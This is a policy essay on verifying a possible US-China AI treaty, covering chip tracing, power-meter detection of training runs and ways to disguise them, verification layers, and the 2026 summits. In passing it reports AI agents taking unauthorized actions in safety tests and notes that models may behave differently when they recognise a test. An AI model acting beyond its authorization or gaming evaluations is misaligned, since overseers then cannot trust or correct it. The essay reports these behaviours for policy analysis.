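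Sales records help investigators estimate the maximum number of chips that could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025. If the treaty tracked all new chips, this hidden stock could not grow, and monitors would mainly have to find chips that already existed when the treaty began.

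There appears to be no published estimate of the overall chance of finding a covert data center or training run. Koopmanschap and Barten say the smallest site that intelligence agencies could find is hard to estimate from public information. The nearest figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

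That is a share of chips, not a probability of detection. Monitors could find 98.5 percent of the chips and still have no chance of detecting a run on the rest. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million chips to China, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 17,000. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours and 10²⁶ in 70 days.

### Checking a data center that everyone knows about

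Researchers have estimated detection probabilities for known sites, but only in simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether readings from a power meter installed outside the operator's control can be used to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. In most large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers wrote a program to track this rhythm as it drifts.

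When the simulated operator did nothing to hide its training runs, the program detected at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, the operator also needed about two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model while using the disguise.

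These are encouraging numbers, but nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data center. It works only when the chips train in step with each other, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set it off. It also wouldn't show that a declared training run was bigger than the operator said. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, monitors who repeated the day-long test every day at 500 innocent sites would get about 180 false alarms a year.

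Monitors could also check the records themselves, for example by re-running a sample of the declared work. If 1 percent of the records were false and monitors re-ran the work behind 300 chosen at random, they would find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time, assuming they could reliably recognize one. Monitors would learn nothing this way about chips that have no records.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They describe these layers as largely independent. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it about 98 percent of the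 time.

That calculation is too optimistic for now, because Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need little new technology, and if each again had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 88 percent. But all three depend on people, so a government that staffed a secret project with a few loyal employees might defeat them together, and in the worst case the three would catch no more violations than one layer alone.

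Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train a large model across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so monitors will have to cover small data centers too. They also think spying and satellites can show roughly how much a rival is investing in computing, but not reliably what it is computing.

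### Detection before the violation pays off

Suppose monitors have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret AI project. Over three years, their chance of discovering it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If the project produces results after one year, they have only a 30 percent chance of finding it in time. If it takes ten years, that chance rises to about 97 percent.

The AI Futures Project thinks a government that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with it. If so, slow monitoring might be good enough. But that forecast depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that would take 10,000 chips 117 days to train today would take the same chips 13 days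 two years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

The training run may also be too short to catch. If monitors have a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation each year, they have only about a 1 percent chance of detecting a 12-day run. If a government needed two years to collect the chips and build the site, monitors would have a 51 percent chance of discovering the preparations before training began. They would not have that chance if the data center had been finished and hidden before the treaty was signed.

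Scher and colleagues plan for this. Under their draft, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest above 16 within two years. These deadlines roughly match the time each size of cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations. The schedule is sensible, but nobody has shown that a government could meet it against a rival that was hiding chips.

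Late discovery is more damaging with AI training than with hidden missiles, which inspectors may still find years later. A training run may last only a few days, and afterward the developer has a model that it can copy and store almost anywhere. According to Daley, a regime that detects the run only after it ends "provides information, not a warning." He therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

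### If the rival mainly wants security

Under the spiral model, an American official would ask which undeclared training runs could seriously change the balance of power. A run just over the reporting threshold probably couldn't, and a Chinese company might have left it unreported without the government knowing. The official would ask Beijing about it privately and expect to answer similar questions about American companies.

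Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁴ operations, but a model has to reach 10²⁶ before it is dangerous. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about three years to get there, so monitors would have time to find it. They would have to find a cluster of 10,000 within about four months. This is Harold Brown's double bind again, in which a site small enough to hide is too slow to matter. The argument works if the rival isn't trying to hide anything large, but it would fail for a concealed site of 100,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ in 12 days.

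An official who thought China was probably a security-seeker might accept that risk. In the earlier calculation, a government that saw a 10 percent chance of facing an opportunist needed a detection probability of only 0.11. But the official would insist on reviewing the threshold often, because if efficiency tripled each year, after two years the 1,000-chip cluster could do the same work in only about four months.

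How early monitors must detect a training run depends on how long the other side needs to respond and how soon the model could be used against it. Suppose the United States would need six months to train a comparable model or strengthen its defenses, and China would need a year to turn its new model into a military advantage. Washington could then learn of the run up to six months after it ended and still respond in time. If the model could be used for cyberattacks as soon as training ended, Washington would have to learn of the run well before then.

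This official would also worry about the 180 false alarms a year, since public accusations might frighten China into starting a secret project of its own.

### If the rival is an opportunist

An official who holds the deterrence model would start with the places where monitoring is weakest. A detection probability of 0.87 at a site with a power meter would not reassure this official much if the rival can train somewhere without one. The official would probably reject an agreement if some chips could not be accounted for at the start, just as Heritage worried about SS-20 launchers missing from the original count. If 10,000 to 100,000 chips may be hidden, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations is almost unenforceable, because those chips could reach it in about a day.

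Monitoring would have another serious gap if a training run could be split among small sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume. The strict answer is to monitor almost every cluster. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. They judge that satellites can't help find clusters that small and that inspections can't be relied on to find them.

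The official would also object to what the treaty doesn't cover. A rival could use better training methods to build the kind of model the threshold was meant to reveal while staying under it. It could also improve a finished model, without a new training run, by giving it more computation when it answers questions. Daley accepts that training computation is a temporary warning sign and will not remain a good measure of what a model can do.

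Koopmanschap and Barten leave Iklé's question of what happens after detection out of their analysis. Restoring the balance would be difficult, because inspectors could never be sure they had destroyed every copy of a model. Daley suggests responding with stricter inspection or a suspension of market access. A rival that valued the model more than market access would train it and accept the penalty, however good the monitoring was.

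By this standard, current monitoring could not support the agreement at a low threshold, though it would come closer to supporting it at a high one. If the threshold were 10²⁷ operations, a secret run would need four months to reach it with 100,000 hidden chips and about three years with 10,000. An opportunist that expected so little from a secret run would also be easier to deter. But a higher threshold leaves more training undeclared, and the official would have to be confident that none of it was dangerous.

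### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Stricter monitoring would expose more of each country's AI industry, which Daley argues could leave the two sides further from agreement even as monitoring improves. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information shows how quickly a country could expand its AI work in a crisis, and which sites support its military.

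AI would make the information shared for verification more revealing. An analyst might be able to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of simple compliance reports, especially by combining them with satellite images, hiring records and scientific papers. The inspected government also has to consider what analysts could infer from today's data with future systems, so it restricts what it will share, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the treaty use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected government more worried about spying.

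In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is impossible if inspection gives the monitoring state too much of an advantage in a conflict. Daley in effect predicts that AI will increase that advantage. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect. Better equipment could instead reduce the advantage, as the sensor at Votkinsk did.

Several proposals try to do the same for AI. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have checked. Computers there could examine confidential records and report only whether the work complied. Both governments would have to trust the chips in that building, which might be the hardest part to arrange.

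The scheme proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by recording a digital fingerprint of the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal it, so auditors could later check that the operator had not altered its records. The scheme doesn't limit secret communication into the data center. Small amounts of information might also leave disguised as hardware failures, which the paper estimates would occur about 96 times a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips.

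A rival might learn about the size of a model and how the chips are connected even from a power meter, because the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues use to detect training depends partly on both.

Daley wants negotiators to require "filterability," meaning that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the system collected and kept. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filterability would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Such a system also could not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

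He also proposes that American and Chinese experts test monitoring systems together before their governments set negotiating positions. The experts would agree on which kinds of cheating to simulate, then measure how much of it the systems caught, how quickly, and what secrets the systems revealed. Seismologists spent two decades doing similar work as a group for the nuclear test ban. AI experts would have to work much faster and repeat their tests often as training methods improved.

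## What Washington and Beijing believe about each other on AI

Joint experiments could show American and Chinese experts how well a monitoring system works, but each government's view of whether it is good enough would depend partly on what it thinks the other wants from AI. Almost all the evidence of these beliefs comes from public statements, which governments write with an audience in mind. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran a survey experiment in both countries, but it dealt with the security dilemma in general. No comparable survey seems to have asked experts or the public what they think the other country intends to do with AI.

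### American views of China

Recent American strategy documents focus more on winning than on China's motives. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, consider this a failing. They point out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions China only twice, never in connection with its political goals. The National Security Strategy of that November emphasized China's economic challenge, although the strategy from Trump's first term had treated China as one of the main revisionist powers. They also object to a line in the 2026 National Defense Strategy about "a decent peace" that China could accept, which they consider unsupported.

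Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found the administration's documents confrontational. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao took their talk of "winning the AI race" as a sign that Washington had made AI a national security matter. Both readings are possible because a government can want to win a race without any particular theory of why its rival is competing.

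Many politicians' remarks also don't show whether the speaker thinks China is frightened or greedy. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that President Trump, when asked in September whether the industry should slow down, said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge.

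Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with China, seems to expect both conflict and common interest. "Our interests will not always coincide," he said in a November speech, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He later called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. But in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said competition would not affect an understanding about military AI.

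Dodge and Hochberg hold a nearly pure version of the deterrence model. They think Beijing wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, it "intends to cheat," knowing that American law will hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies can ignore it. Second, China is behind in advanced models and the chips that run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud computing, chipmaking tools and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

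As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements, schemes to evade American chip restrictions, and a cyber-espionage campaign that the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organizations and broken into roughly four. Less than four months before the disclosure, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

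This is good evidence that China spies and evades restrictions it never accepted. It is weaker evidence of how China would treat a limit it had agreed to in exchange for something it valued, though the trade record is more relevant to that question. Dodge and Hochberg's second reason also fits a security-seeker, since a weaker country that feared a permanent American lead would want limits too. They treat Chinese interest in arms control as a sign of bad faith and would hardly see a refusal as a sign of good faith, so it is hard to see what Beijing could do to change their minds.

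Many of the people who build American AI want a different policy. On July 28, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also talked with the White House about such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

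The statement calls for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. One reason it gives is that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This describes a security dilemma, and a person can accept that description without deciding whether China is an opportunist. But the most prominent signatories work for American companies, so the statement provides little evidence of what Chinese developers think.

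Amodei then combined both models in one essay, published on September 12. He called on AI companies to slow down but warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

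### Chinese views of the United States

Chinese officials generally describe AI as a shared danger and American policy as an obstacle to dealing with it. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called AI a driver of "shared prosperity and common security" and said it must stay under human control. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering. After Xi visited Washington that month, the state media commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (China Economic Net, 2026) urged both countries to give up zero-sum thinking. It argued that technology and trade barriers raise costs for everyone and that regular talks could reduce misjudgment.

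In these statements the conflict is mostly unnecessary, as in the spiral model, but almost all the blame falls on Washington. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times, a state newspaper, went further (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). They said that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who want to race ahead both aim to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony, and they attributed this aim to anxiety about China catching up.

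That describes Glaser's greedy and insecure state. Beijing has no obvious policy for dealing with such a state, because Chinese restraint might calm its anxiety but also reward its wish for hegemony.

Xiao's account is closer to the spiral model, and he refers directly to the security dilemma. Washington sees Chinese AI as a challenge to the whole international system, while many Chinese see American-led AI rules as an exclusive club meant to hold China back. Both governments then judge any proposal by whether it helps the other side, even when they agree about the risk. Xiao considers strategic trust unrealistic for now and recommends narrow cooperation to make miscalculation less likely, such as sharing accident information and keeping a crisis channel open.

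Xiao also says that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing could take an American request for inspections as proof that it is too soon to cooperate.

Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, rejects the idea that trust has to come first. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because neither side could depend on the other's good intentions. For AI, Dong wants independent testers to check a model's most dangerous abilities before release, using tests that others can repeat. Developers would also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of these facts to outsiders without revealing the model.

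Dong thinks terms like "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy that protect American companies and make export controls look respectable. But Dong also states the American concern more fairly than most Chinese officials do, conceding that even a sincere Chinese safety pledge offers Washington little reassurance without outside verification.

The proposal resembles Coe and Vaynman's argument that monitoring can replace trust, but tests and records can show only that a declared model behaves as its developer claims. They can't rule out an undeclared model, which is what an American who considered China an opportunist would worry about most. Dong accepts that verification must assume that someone will try to evade it, and that it must be continuous because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

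Dong and Xiao depart somewhat from the official line, but neither defends American chip controls or suggests that American fears are mostly justified. That omission is weak evidence of what Chinese experts believe, because a Chinese scholar who held such views would have good reason not to publish them.

### Three summits in 2026

The two governments had tried talking about AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

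After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society took this as a sign that American institutions were less ready for talks, but a suspicious Chinese official could have taken it as reluctance.

A false alarm may have added some urgency. During the conflict with Iran that spring, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN revealed this on September 18, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Two days later, negotiators met in New York for talks that included AI. The Chinese side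 called the talks candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Huxiu connects the two events, but neither government had.

Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published almost identical terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrases with "AI" in place of "SI." According to the American text, the next exchange would take place "by November 2026"; the Chinese text has "in November 2026."

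According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not use it. More seriously, neither text defined an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, called for the next session to settle which incidents governments must report, how quickly and in what detail. It also called for consequences for failing to report. Huxiu identified a dispute over who would decide that an incident was serious, with China unwilling to let one side set the definition. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November, public statements still didn't reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

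Bessent had said that the third summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met there on November 19, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, a Xinhua report reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement. It says Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer.

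It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. On November 24, a Caixin op-ed on what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published any results.

### What an opportunist would also do

The agreements of 2026 commit both governments to little more than talking. An opportunistic government would also have signed them, since it would risk almost nothing and might learn something about its rival. Someone who distrusted China or the United States in April therefore had no strong reason to change their mind by December.

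The leaders' friendliness in Shenzhen was even easier to fake. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports hand-holding and a brief hug, and Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi. Such contact may still affect what Trump believes, as Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped to change his view of the Soviet Union. But it can also mislead, as when Chamberlain met Hitler and came away thinking he could be trusted.

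The table gives a rough judgment of which acts on AI would be more informative.

| Act | What a security-seeker would risk | Would an opportunist do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing risks and testing methods | Very little | Yes |
| Promising human control of military decisions | Very little | Yes, because outsiders can hardly check |
| Reporting an incident the other side already knows about | Some embarrassment | Usually |
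| Reporting an incident the other side could not have discovered | Embarrassment, and clues about its systems | Only if it wanted to build a reputation |
| Testing monitoring tools together at a special site | Some technical secrets | Probably, partly to learn how to evade them |
| Opening one declared data center | Commercial and perhaps military secrets | Yes, if it could train models elsewhere |
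| Registering all its chips and admitting inspectors to any suspicious site | Many more secrets | Unlikely, unless it had already hidden enough chips |

Incident reports could be among the most useful signals because a government can send one without a treaty. Suppose Washington thinks China is equally likely to be a security-seeker or an opportunist. Suppose also that in one year out of five, China has a serious incident that outsiders can't detect, and that a security-seeker would report it 60 percent of the time and an opportunist 10 percent. A report should then lower Washington's estimate that China is an opportunist from 50 to about 14 percent. A year without a report should raise it only to about 53 percent, because there was probably nothing to report.

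Silence on the channel would therefore be poor evidence of bad faith, and reports of minor incidents would be weak evidence of good faith, since an opportunist might admit a few small failures so that its rival would believe it later. It would also matter whose system had failed. In August 2026, as Dong notes, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. A government that reported similar behavior in its own military systems would reveal much more.

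Even a channel that both sides used honestly might not have prevented the mistake about the cargo ship. The American military could have asked Beijing what was on board, but an officer who believed the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts would have expected China to lie or to warn the crew.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which included the American measurements in Kazakhstan and similar Soviet ones in Nevada, is a precedent for joint tests. The AI equivalent would be easier to arrange, because experts could build a test site that contained no real secrets. But for the same reason, agreeing to take part would reveal little about intent. An opportunist could attend, learn which disguises worked and keep its best one hidden. A rival's later willingness to install a tool that its own experts had failed to fool would reveal much more.

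Washington has fewer ways to reassure Beijing than the table suggests, because most American AI belongs to private companies. It could let China buy better chips, but that would give up part of its advantage. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. Permitting such sales is an ambiguous signal, because a government that wanted revenue or Chinese dependence on American suppliers would also permit them. China's small orders are equally ambiguous, since a country would prefer to make its own chips whether it feared a cutoff or was determined to overtake the United States.

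### Why either side might learn slowly

Chip controls may be the largest obstacle because the two governments disagree about what they show. Suppose Beijing starts with an even chance that the United States is an opportunist, and thinks an opportunist would impose such controls 95 percent of the time. The controls should then raise its estimate to only about 54 percent if it thinks a security-seeker would impose them 80 percent of the time, but to about 83 percent if it thinks a security-seeker would do so only 20 percent of the time. American officials tend to think that any responsible government would keep advanced chips from a military rival, but the Global Times experts evidently don't.

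The controls also affect how Beijing interprets other American acts. Because Amodei's proposal to slow down AI came with a request to tighten the controls, Chinese critics saw it as a plan to stay ahead. Without that request, it might have looked like restraint. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. If the controls work, they may also make a secret Chinese AI project less likely to succeed, and a government that thinks China is an opportunist could reasonably accept more Chinese suspicion for that benefit.

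According to Huxiu, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said before the September agreement that chip controls were not on the agenda. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model, and China still went ahead with the talks. Keeping these disputes separate probably made agreement easier, but it also means the dialogue leaves out much of the conduct from which each side infers the other's intentions.

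Weak institutions also make each country's conduct harder to interpret. Asia Society describes a gap in both countries between agencies that understand advanced models and agencies with authority over them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with companies but cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the center's new director four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of its most advanced models.

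A government might therefore make a sincere promise that its companies didn't keep, and its rival could easily mistake the failure for deceit. Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse inspectors, and outsiders may have no other way to check because software leaves so little physical trace. Beijing could be unable to tell an American laboratory protecting a new training method from one hiding a violation.

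Trump and Xi have had plenty of contact. They met three times between May and November, with a fourth meeting planned for December, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev took about two and a half years to hold their four summits. The problem is that AI is changing faster than missiles did. A country that had been honest about the models of 2026 might be more tempted to cheat over a later model that promised a decisive advantage, so its good record would be less reassuring than the same record on a weapon that changed little.

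### Monitoring first or trust first

Optimists generally answer that neither government has to change its mind about the other first. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, argues that verification tools would let the two countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It is developing a trial system that re-runs some of a computer's work to check what the operator declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

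The tools would check narrow claims. An operator might have to prove that its chips were only running finished models, or that a training run followed agreed code and data. Engineers can begin work on the tools now, while governments are still arguing about intentions, but each government would have to decide whether to let its rival use them. The Soviet Union admitted the official American team to its nuclear test site only after relations had improved considerably.

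Some American officials may be more willing to cooperate than Washington as a whole. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperation and build trust before the federal government acted. California could exchange safety practices, but it couldn't promise what the US military would do.

Dodge and Hochberg think the whole effort is misguided. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, without any change that an inspector could see. This is a strong objection to a treaty on how countries use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, which requires many chips and a lot of electricity.

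Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing power, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings." Yet they want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, which would require it to track where both go. If the supply is concentrated enough for export controls to work, monitors could use the same concentration to count chips. If smuggling and cloud access make counting hopeless, they also weaken export controls. Controls can still be useful when some chips get through, however, whereas a few missing chips might be enough to break a treaty's strict limit.

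Asia Society's skepticism is more limited. It expects an AI treaty to be out of reach for now, but thinks one or two years of work might produce expert exchanges and some narrow measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. It warns that presidential support without capable agencies behind it creates "a channel rather than a process." Xiao would probably be satisfied with a channel if it made a dangerous misunderstanding less likely.

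Neither government has yet sent the other a signal that required enough sacrifice to test whether the recipient can change its mind. Either could send the first such signal by using the incident channel to admit a serious failure that the other would never have discovered.
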